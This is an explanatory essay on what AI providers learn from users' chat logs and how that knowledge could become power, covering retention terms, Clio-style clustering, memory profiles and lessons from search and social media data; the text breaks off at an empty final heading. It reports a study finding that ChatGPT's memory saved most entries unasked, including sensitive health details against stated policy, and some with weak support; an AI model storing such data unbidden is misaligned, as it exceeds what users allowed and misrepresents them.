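# What AI providers learn from users' reasoning, and the power it gives them

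## What AI providers can see of their users' thinking

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model for other people. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude, Google runs Gemini and Meta runs Meta AI. The models mostly run on computers the provider controls, so the provider receives what users type or upload, and it usually keeps a copy of both that input and the model's answer. People ask these systems about recipes and homework, but they also share plans they have told nobody else about, drafts they are unhappy with, and reasons they have not settled on yet. Whether holding these records gives a few companies power, and over whom, is an open question in AI governance.

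### One decision, as the provider records it

Someone thinking of leaving her job might work through the decision with ChatGPT over a week, on a personal account. On Monday she asks whether to resign before or after the annual bonus. On Wednesday she raises doubts: her savings would last four months, her partner is against it, and she suspects she is only angry with one manager. On Friday she pastes in a resignation letter and revises it three times. She removes a complaint about the manager, moves her leaving date back a month, and in the last version offers to stay on part-time.

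| Step | What the provider holds | What others have |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for advice | The full question, the hour, the account behind it | A search engine would have a few keywords and the pages she opened; her employer has nothing |
| She raises doubts | Her savings, her partner's objection, her suspicion about her own motive, and the answers she argued with | A friend may hear part of it, in the version she is willing to tell a friend |
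| She pastes the letter | A complete draft with the names of the firm and the manager | Her employer has nothing until she sends it |
| She revises it three times | Four versions in order, with the instructions that explain each change | Her employer sees the last version at most |

If she decides to stay, her employer never learns that she had a decision to make. The provider still has the record of her deliberation, including that she would have accepted part-time work. A cloud word processor might also keep her four drafts, but not the reasoning that led from one to the next. The provider's record contains only what she typed, though, and she may have exaggerated the quarrel or left out the job offer she was hoping for.

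A conversation log is the stored record of what a user sent and what the model answered, with account and time data. In OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) the company lists what it collects around the text: name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, the internet address and time of each request, the device, and the general area the device is in. Had she attached the letter as a file in the Mac app, OpenAI would have stored the file in the cloud and tied it to her account, as the company explains in *How is data retained in the macOS app?*

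Retention is how long a provider keeps logs. Memory is a feature that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, so someone who mentions a shaky job may later get an answer about mortgages that takes it into account. In June 2026, OpenAI extended memory on ChatGPT Business accounts to draw on past chats, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Memory on those accounts had previously relied on details that users saved by hand.

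### What changes with the type of account

On consumer accounts, OpenAI keeps conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for text it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training. It deletes temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, within 30 days, with the same security and legal exceptions. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025. According to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026), it now keeps the data of users who do not opt out of training for five years, up from the previous standard of 30 days.

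OpenAI (2026) promises organizations with business accounts that it does not train on their data by default, and it lets Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers decide how long it keeps their data. These terms protect the organization more than the person typing, because administrators of a business account can access the content of its members' chats, as OpenAI tells users in its consumer policy. If the woman in the example had drafted her letter in her firm's workspace, the employer she was thinking of leaving could have read it. Signing up on her own with a work email address would still carry a small risk, because OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists.

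Developers reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A person using a budgeting app or a legal research tool may be talking to an OpenAI model without knowing it. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and that by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Some functions keep data longer. For example, conversations saved with OpenAI's storage service stay there until the developer deletes them.

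Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after it has responded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot review such content. The text still reaches the provider's computers while the model runs, so the term limits only what the company keeps. Customers need approval to get it, and there are exceptions. OpenAI retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw a model from zero data retention for a particular customer where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then to keep and read the content its classifiers flag.

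Zero data retention has become harder to maintain for the most capable models, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had required 30-day data retention for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic softened the rule soon afterwards. OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

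According to Cape, a mobile carrier that sells itself on privacy, OpenAI lets a limited number of authorized staff read consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, or improve models where the user allows it, and it records each access. Usercentrics, which sells consent-management software, lists narrower grounds for ChatGPT Enterprise: handling incidents, recovering a conversation with the user's explicit permission, and meeting legal obligations. Both firms rely on OpenAI's own statements, which neither has checked. Staff access is only a small part of what a provider can see, because software can sort every conversation it holds without an employee reading any of them, as OpenAI's economists have demonstrated.

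### How much of the traffic is reasoning

OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. In December, the Chinese news site DoNews, relaying Bloomberg, reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that the company now says "over 1.2 billion", with more than 100 million of them paying. The number of people is lower. A 2025 study from inside OpenAI counted signed-in users by email address and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts or two devices could count twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) found no reliable public estimate of the difference, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

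*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, was the first large account of ChatGPT's everyday use drawn from OpenAI's own logs. Anthropic had already used its own tool, Clio, to sort Claude conversations, but those came from far fewer users. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. An internal tool removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher saw the text. To check the method, the team ran the same classifiers on a public set of chats and compared the results with human judgments.

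They sorted messages by what the user wanted. Asking made up 49% of messages and means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. Doing, where the user wants the model to produce something, made up 40%. Expressing, where the user wants neither, made up the remaining 11%. By late June 2025, Asking had grown to 51.6% and Doing had fallen to 34.6%.

The 49% of messages classed as Asking include factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln, so the figure doesn't measure how often people think aloud. A closer measure is the share classed as Practical Guidance, or advice fitted to the particular user, which was about 29%. Another comes from matching messages to a US government list of work activities, where 8.5% of all messages, and 14.9% of those about work, fell under making decisions and solving problems. Relationships and personal reflection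 made up only 1.9% of messages, but users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even that share is around 50 million a day.

The study's finding on writing is the most similar to the resignation letter example. In about two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or summarize text they supplied, and in only a third did they ask for something new. Since writing accounted for 24% of messages by mid-2025, roughly one message in six was a request to work on existing text. Not all of that text was the user's own. David Deming, a Harvard economist and a co-author of the study, gave examples in the Harvard Gazette article *The fear* that included critiquing op-eds, which most users presumably did not write. The study does not report how many of the supplied texts were private drafts.

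Chatterji and colleagues' sample also excludes business accounts, deleted conversations, and everyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training, although the provider still logs the chats of people who opt out. People with something sensitive to discuss are probably more likely to delete or opt out, in which case the published shares understate what reaches the provider.

The researchers also matched the messages of about 130,000 users to their occupation and education, using public data that an outside vendor assembled. They could run only approved queries, and only on groups of at least 100 people, so they never saw an individual's job next to that person's messages. The parties involved chose these limits. Without them, the same match would connect a set of questions to a named profession, and perhaps to a named person.

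A provider's record of each user also covers more subjects over time. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reported that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A provider that first saw someone's coding questions may later see their questions about a lease.

### Collection beyond the chat window

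Until recently a provider knew what users chose to tell it. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT Mac app that records what a person does in other programs. It logs clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. If the woman with the resignation letter turned it on, it could record that she had reopened the draft late on Sunday, changed a line and closed it again, without her pasting anything into ChatGPT.

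The feature is off by default and covers only the apps and sites the user includes, according to OpenAI's instructions. It takes no screenshots, records no sound, and leaves out private browsing. On business accounts, an administrator has to enable it before any member can opt in. The raw events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, IT Brief Australia reported, and OpenAI's servers process them into written memories that the app saves on the user's machine as unencrypted text. The lasting record is therefore on the user's machine, where other software on the same account may be able to read it, and OpenAI handles the material only temporarily.

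A second addition, the Apple Messages plugin, lets ChatGPT search and read a user's text messages, including those from people who never agreed to share them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT does so only when a request calls for it. The privacy company Proton objected that the messages belong to two people, and only one of them installed the plugin. A friend's text saying "don't resign" could end up in a ChatGPT conversation even if the friend had never used a chatbot. Google has also widened its collection. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that the company will train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out.

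### From knowledge to power

Power, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to bring about outcomes through knowledge that others lack. Suppose her employer knew that she would stay for a part-time contract. It could offer exactly that and no more, and save the cost of a raise. The provider has this knowledge and the employer does not. Having it is not yet power, because the provider would have to find the fact among billions of messages, have some use for it, and be free to use it. The argument that providers gain power from their users' reasoning therefore has four premises:

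1. Providers see reasoning that nobody else sees.
2. They can turn it into usable knowledge.
3. They can act on that knowledge to their advantage.
4. Existing checks do not stop them.

The evidence that providers can see their users' thinking is strong for consumer accounts and weaker elsewhere. An employer can view the content of its own workspace, and under zero data retention the provider sees the text but keeps no log of it. Even on consumer accounts, much of the traffic is trivia or requests to edit other people's writing.

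The second premise covers two kinds of knowledge. An individual profile is what a provider knows or has inferred about one identifiable user. A population pattern is a fact about many users together, such as a rise in resignation letters from one industry, and a provider can know it without knowing who any of them is. The argument works only if its later premises hold for the same kind of knowledge as its earlier ones. For example, it would fail if providers could legally exploit only population patterns and those were worth little, even if the individual profiles were detailed.

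The third premise depends on whether the logs help a company sell, persuade or compete better than it could without them. There is also a difference between what a provider could do, what it has an incentive to do, and what it is known to have done. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Axios that, without strong privacy protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist." She was predicting how companies would respond to commercial pressure, so evidence of what they have done has to come from elsewhere.

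Some of the checks in the fourth premise make it technically impossible for a provider to read what a user sends. Others, including most of the account terms above, are promises by a company that could read it, so how well they protect users depends on the company's reasons for keeping them.

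## How conversation logs become knowledge about people and populations

To use what it sees of its users' reasoning, a provider has to turn it into individual profiles or population patterns. Real providers hold both, but we can imagine two that don't. Archive holds every conversation anyone has had with its model, but it has no accounts and can't tell which conversations came from the same person. Diary has a single user and holds everything she has typed for three years.

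### A purchase, a minister and an election

Suppose Diary's user is buying a car. Diary has a record of her budget, her promise to her partner not to borrow, and her admission that she gives in when a salesperson brings up safety. A dealer could use all of this to make one sale. Archive has no record of her, but its millions of conversations with car buyers show which worries put people off a particular model and what discount overcomes them. A manufacturer could use this to change its prices or the car. Archive therefore has less power than Diary over her purchase, but more over the market.

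If she mentions her budget and two children in a conversation, Archive can still compare it with thousands of similar ones and predict which car she will choose. That prediction can be useful even though Archive couldn't recognize her the next day, because she may have bought the car by then.

Diary's power over a minister depends almost entirely on whether he uses it. If he uses it while deciding whether to approve a merger, Diary has a record of his doubts about the case and the statements he drafted and dropped. A company that wanted the merger could aim its lobbying at those doubts, or threaten to reveal them. Archive could tell him what the public is asking about the merger, which might earn it some goodwill but would give it no leverage over him. Archive may also have his drafts, with no account attached to show that they are his. But a draft speech tends to identify its author, and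 a search for the names of the merging firms might find it.

In an election, Archive has the advantage instead. Diary's user has one vote, so Diary has almost no influence over the outcome unless she is a candidate or runs a campaign. Archive can see which issues undecided voters raise, which arguments they find hard to answer, and how both change from week to week. It would still need a way to reach those voters, or a campaign willing to pay for this information.

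So a profile is most valuable when one person's decision matters a great deal, while a pattern is most valuable when many small decisions add up. Profiles and patterns also make each other more useful. Diary may contain a record that its user revised a resignation letter three times, but that record can't show how often people who do that go on to resign. A provider with millions of linked histories could estimate how often they do.

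### How Clio finds patterns

In December 2024, Anthropic published a detailed method for finding patterns across a population. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses Claude models to read large numbers of conversations and report what they have in common, so that no employee has to read them. The earlier example of the woman with the resignation letter can show how it works, if we now suppose that she uses Claude.

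Clio takes a random sample of conversations and extracts features from each, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary software computes some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user is asking for. The model is instructed to leave out names and other private details. From her Friday conversation, it might write that the user wants help revising a resignation letter. If it follows its instructions, it omits the firm and the manager at this step.

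Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with one center point per cluster, assigns each summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. There can be many thousands of clusters. Clio discards any that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it would drop a cluster made up of forty drafts from one user.

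A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to exclude anything private. There can be thousands of descriptions, too many to read through, so Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, and those into broader ones still. The paper gives an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A request for a caption about video marketing went into a cluster on social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster on social media content, which was itself part of one on digital marketing.

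As a last check, a model grades the descriptions for privacy on a five-point scale, and Clio removes the clusters that fail. A grade of 1 means the text could single out an individual. The lowest passing grade, 3, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Analysts see only the remaining clusters, shown as a map or a tree that they can color by language or other facets.

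All this is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

Anthropic's own team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations, which it generated in 15 languages across 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there.

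To test privacy, the team followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below for privacy. A model did this grading too. It was right on 98% of a separate set of test examples, but a type of private detail that Claude tends to overlook could get past both the system and the grading model. The paper itself warns that failures at different stages may be correlated.

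### What Clio found, and how it leads back to accounts

Some of Clio's results were of general interest. For example, conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than usual to be about caring for the elderly. Clio also found a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them.

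To identify accounts to ban, Anthropic's safety team runs a version of Clio that omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes this version to users and says that only a small number of authorized staff can see its results. In the months before the 2024 election, Anthropic ran it on conversations about US politics to look for misuse, and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material. Nothing in the paper suggests that the company used these results for political ends. But the same conversations and much the same software can yield either anonymous patterns or a list of accounts, depending on settings and access rules that Anthropic controls.

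Tamkin and colleagues also warn that a description that identifies nobody could still reveal something sensitive about a community, and that someone could misuse a Clio-like system to violate civil liberties. The privacy and civil liberties experts Anthropic consulted raised the question of government access to the data. Anthropic says it limits the risk of misuse by restricting access, keeping summaries instead of full conversations where it can, and leaving geographic analysis out of Clio. Another provider could build a similar system without those limits, since the paper explains the method and the underlying techniques were already in wide use.

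### What has followed the 2024 design

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. In *URANIA*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a similar system using differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and recovered private facts in up to 65% of cases, but in only 2% when the copy used Claude models and 100,000 conversations.

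Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received cluster descriptions and counts but never the conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. That would make high-stakes material a larger share of traffic than earlier research suggested, although the figure depends on Claude's own judgment of which tasks are consequential.

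Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which sets the rules for that test, does not count facts about large anonymous groups as privacy harms. Its example is the discovery that some Claude users are looking for jobs. This rule is reasonable, and research on AI use would be impossible without it, but a recruitment firm might pay well to know which professions had started looking, even without names. Tools like this protect individuals and deliberately preserve population patterns, so even a perfect one would not reduce the power that comes from knowing those patterns. The appendix also covers only what Anthropic shares with outside researchers, and expressly excludes the company's internal use of the tool.

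### How a profile forms

Memory produces the most readable profiles of individual users. While answering, ChatGPT's model can use a tool named "bio" to store notes about the user. A user can ask for a note, or the model can write one unasked when a detail looks useful for later. Users can view, change and delete these notes.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memory entries ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users had obtained their records under EU data protection law and donated them to the researchers. Of the 2,050 memory entries in these records, only 84 (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they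 may have missed a few that users phrased differently.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data from the categories the law protects most strictly, usually health. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not store such sensitive details unless the user asks. Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that someone relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to their doctors.

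Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. A model labeled the entries, and in a sample check its labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% of the time for personal data. The psychological category is also broad. Nearly three quarters of its entries recorded a desire, which the study defines to include preferences, so the category could include a taste in music as well as a fear of failure. Even so, a seller would look first for a record of what someone wants.

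A model classified 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fair guess. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for what appears to be a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the character's new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand.

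Memory holds only some of what a provider could extract. Dash and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message. This produced far more notes, and the share with psychological content rose to as much as 59%. The provider has the full log and could do the same at any time.

OpenAI has also built profiles from whole chat histories. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (June 2025), reproduces a profile that the programmer Simon Willison persuaded ChatGPT to reveal. The profile gave Willison's home town, mentioned his fondness for pelicans, and counted how many of his recent messages had been good or bad interactions. It also noted that he often cross-checks information and asks for alternative sources or recalculations. That last detail describes how he decides what to believe, which would interest anyone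 hoping to persuade him.

Personal traits can still be inferred from a chat history after names are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports on complete ChatGPT histories collected from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The study removed messages in which people described themselves, then used an openly available model to infer their country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history was nearly enough to reach the scores for country and gender.

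The model based many of these answers on stereotypes. It tended to attribute technical questions to men and fluent English to Americans. It mistook half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify anyone over 45. A provider with a newer model and account data would probably do better, but a profile built this way is least reliable for people who don't fit the usual assumptions, and the provider can't tell from the profile who those people are.

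Some uses of conversation logs fall between profiling one person and finding patterns across a population. For example, Anthropic tells people who take part in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

### Detecting a small change

Large samples let a provider notice changes that no ordinary survey could. Suppose that 0.10% of conversations in September are about leaving a job, and 0.12% in October. In a sample of one million conversations from each month, that is 1,000 conversations and then 1,200. Two random samples would differ a little even if nothing had changed, and the standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. For a rare topic it is roughly the square root of the two counts added together:

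√(1,000 + 1,200) ≈ 47 conversations

The increase of 200 is about 4.3 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 50,000 comparisons. A high threshold matters because a provider can watch thousands of topics at once. If it watched 5,000 and flagged every change of at least two standard errors, it would get more than 200 false alarms. With a threshold of 4.3 standard errors, it would expect one false alarm in every ten rounds of 5,000. At Clio's 2024 prices, processing the two samples would cost less than $1,000.

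If the topic came up at the same rates in a poll of 1,000 people, an average of one person would mention it in September and 1.2 in October. The poll would need about 220,000 people each month for the difference between months to reach even two standard errors.

The comparison overstates the provider's advantage, though, because a pollster doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. If 5% of adults are thinking of quitting, a pollster who asks 1,000 of them will find about 50, including people who would never mention it to a chatbot. The provider is better placed to notice something that no pollster had thought to ask about.

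Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, detected a real shift of this sort using only public data. Of 4.30 million conversations, 3.9% had political content, and most of those were practical, such as requests for information or help with a document. Zu compared US conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. Americans did not discuss politics with chatbots much more often after the call, but those who did were more likely to state an opinion, used more emotional language, and took more extreme positions. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change. OpenAI or Google could look for the same effect within hours, using far more conversations.

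### Where the inferences go wrong

The standard error covers only random sampling variation, and 200 extra conversations can have other causes. One person may start many of them. A network of automated accounts, like the one found using Clio, could produce all 200 in an afternoon. Counting accounts instead of conversations would remove the effect of a single busy user, but not that of the network.

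Users are also not a random sample of the population, and the mix of users keeps changing. If a provider signs up many recent graduates in October, questions about jobs will rise even if nobody has become less happy at work. Zu found that the share of conversations that were political was several times higher on some platforms than on others, so a figure from one provider's users may not hold for another's, let alone for voters. Google Flu Trends, which tried to estimate flu cases from searches, had a related problem, because people search for flu for reasons other than having it.

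Automatic labels also add errors. Suppose the labeling model wrongly assigns 0.03% of unrelated conversations to the topic in September, and 0.05% after an update. That increase alone adds about 200 conversations. Constant errors largely cancel out when a provider compares two months, but a change in the error rate can look like a real change in what users discuss. Anthropic warned its research partners that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and advised them to use fixed categories to measure how common something is. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply to conversation topics, not to judgments about a user's feelings or attitudes. The company cautioned that if Claude were asked for everyone's attitude toward running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it.

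People also write as someone else or on someone else's behalf. A novelist may draft a resignation letter for a character, and a daughter may ask about her father's symptoms. Such conversations do little to distort population patterns as long as their share stays about the same. In a profile, each mistake is about a particular person, so the daughter's profile may list her father's illness as her own.

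The hardest problem is working out what a doubt means. On Wednesday the woman with the resignation letter wrote that she might only be angry with one manager. She may have believed it, or she may have been testing whether the model would talk her out of it. Similarly, if thousands of people question a new tax in one month, support for it may be weakening, or its supporters may be preparing for arguments with their relatives. To find out, a provider would have to know what people did afterward, such as whether the woman resigned, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has access only to the conversation.

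## How conversation data compares with search and social media data

Search engines and social networks have collected revealing records about people for more than twenty years, and outsiders have had time to study the results. AI providers have held conversation logs on a large scale only since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the history of search and social media is the best evidence available on what a company can do with such knowledge.

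### A user found and an epidemic misjudged

In August 2006 AOL, then a large internet company, posted about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users on a public website for researchers. It had replaced each user's name with a number, but kept three months of each person's searches under that number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times had identified user 4417749 from her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a nearby subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down, but copies had already spread.

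The reporters could identify Arnold only by linking several of her searches, and the imaginary provider Archive lacks that kind of link. The log was also misleading. It included searches for hand tremors and bipolar disorder, and Arnold told the reporters that she often looked up her friends' ailments. If she had been using a chatbot, she would probably have said she was asking for a friend.

In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, an attempt to learn about a whole population from its searches. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) compared 50 million common search terms with past flu figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and built a model from the 45 that fitted best. On data held back for testing, the model's estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Google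 could produce its estimates in about a day, while the CDC took one to two weeks.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its figure was more than double the CDC's. When 50 million search terms are compared with only 1,152 data points, many will match by coincidence. Google's engineers had already removed searches about high school basketball, whose season also falls in winter. Google had also begun suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led people without flu to search for it.

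A simple projection from the CDC's own figures, which were several weeks old, was more accurate than Google's model. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so the searches did contain useful information, but only for someone who also had a reliable outside measure. A provider that looks for patterns in conversations needs such a measure too. It also has more reason to worry about influencing its own data, because its model writes half of every conversation. If an update made the model ask about stress more often, conversations about stress would become more common.

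### What Facebook could predict, and what it could change

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested how much Facebook likes reveal about people. Their 58,466 American volunteers shared their likes and profile details, and many also took psychological tests. The researchers made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of about 56,000 liked items, then reduced the columns to 100 dimensions. They used these dimensions to predict each trait for people left out of the training data.

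For traits with two categories, the team reported how often the model would correctly tell which user was which, given a random user from each category. Guessing would give 50%. The model scored 95% for Black and white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model mostly relied on likes with no obvious connection to the trait. It was much worse at predicting personality, where its predictions correlated with test scores at 0.43 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness.

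Conversations aren't necessarily better for this purpose. Zaman and Garimella's model was less accurate on gender, but it used chat histories without self-descriptions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Likes may be enough for a company that only wants to know a user's age, sex and party. But a like for a motorcycle page doesn't show whether the user is about to buy a motorcycle, or what is stopping him.

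Facebook also tested how it could affect users' behavior. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million adults saw a banner at the top of their feed with a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and photos of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the banner without the photos, and 613,000 saw no banner. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched about six million users to public voting records and found that turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the banner with photos than among those who saw no banner. The banner without photos had no detectable effect. The paper estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 as its influence spread from friend to friend.

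The second experiment was about mood. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some posts with positive words, or some with negative words, out of the feeds of a portion of 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that when Facebook held back positive posts, people used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, and a change in someone's wording may not reflect a change in how they feel. Many people were angry that Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking for consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this.

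Facebook needed very little knowledge of individuals for either experiment. It needed a list of friends, a program that counts words, and control over what appeared on the screen. The voting banner changed many small decisions with nearly the same message for everyone. Facebook could have used predictions like Kosinski's to show the banner mainly to one party's supporters, but there is no evidence that it did.

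### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. In 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people, up to 87 million by Facebook's later estimate. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had gathered the data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed his app, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect likes and profile details from their friends as well. The plan was to learn from the quiz takers which likes go with which traits, and use that to predict the traits of everyone else.

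Cambridge Analytica advertised up to 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in 2016 that the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Many people concluded that it had found a way to manipulate elections.

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 after her office searched the firm's premises and examined its computers. She found that the 5,000 figure may have been exaggerated, that the firm had used widely available methods and a lot of commercially available data, and that some of its own staff doubted what it told clients. She also found that it had done no work on the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries. Kogan said that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's personality traits wrong as to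 get them all right, although by then he had good reason to play down his work. Confessore and Hakim reported in the New York Times in 2017 that, in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else.

The privacy violation was real, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over this and other failures. The inquiries showed that public fear of the firm rested largely on its own sales pitch. They didn't measure whether the firm's advertising changed any votes, so they can't rule out an effect.

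The Cambridge Analytica case is weaker evidence about companies that collect their own data. The firm got its data on users' likes secondhand and had to buy advertising space like any other customer. It couldn't change the feeds of 60 million people, as Facebook did in 2010, and learn the same day who had responded.

### How search data protected Google's position

Data gave Google a more durable kind of power without the company needing to profile anyone. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. The case was mainly about contracts under which Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, and about half of all US searches came through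 access points covered by these deals.

The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) is one side's account of the case, but it cites the court's findings on why those searches mattered. Each search records what the person typed, which result they chose, and whether they came back to try another. A search engine uses these records to decide which pages to include, interpret misspelled queries, rank results and test new features. Better results attract more users, who bring more data and advertising revenue. Google then spent part of that revenue on the next round of default deals.

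A search engine with few users has less data to improve its results, which makes it harder to attract more users. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised the money it needed and eventually answered 60% of queries from its own index. It still closed within four years, partly because it couldn't get good distribution.

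The valuable knowledge here was which results satisfy people who type a particular phrase. This is a pattern across many users, and Google would have gained almost as much from it without knowing who any of them were. It is harder to say how much of Google's dominance came from data. The court found that the contracts were not the only reason Google had kept its monopoly, and the company says it won by having the better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

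### What the court ordered, and where the case stands

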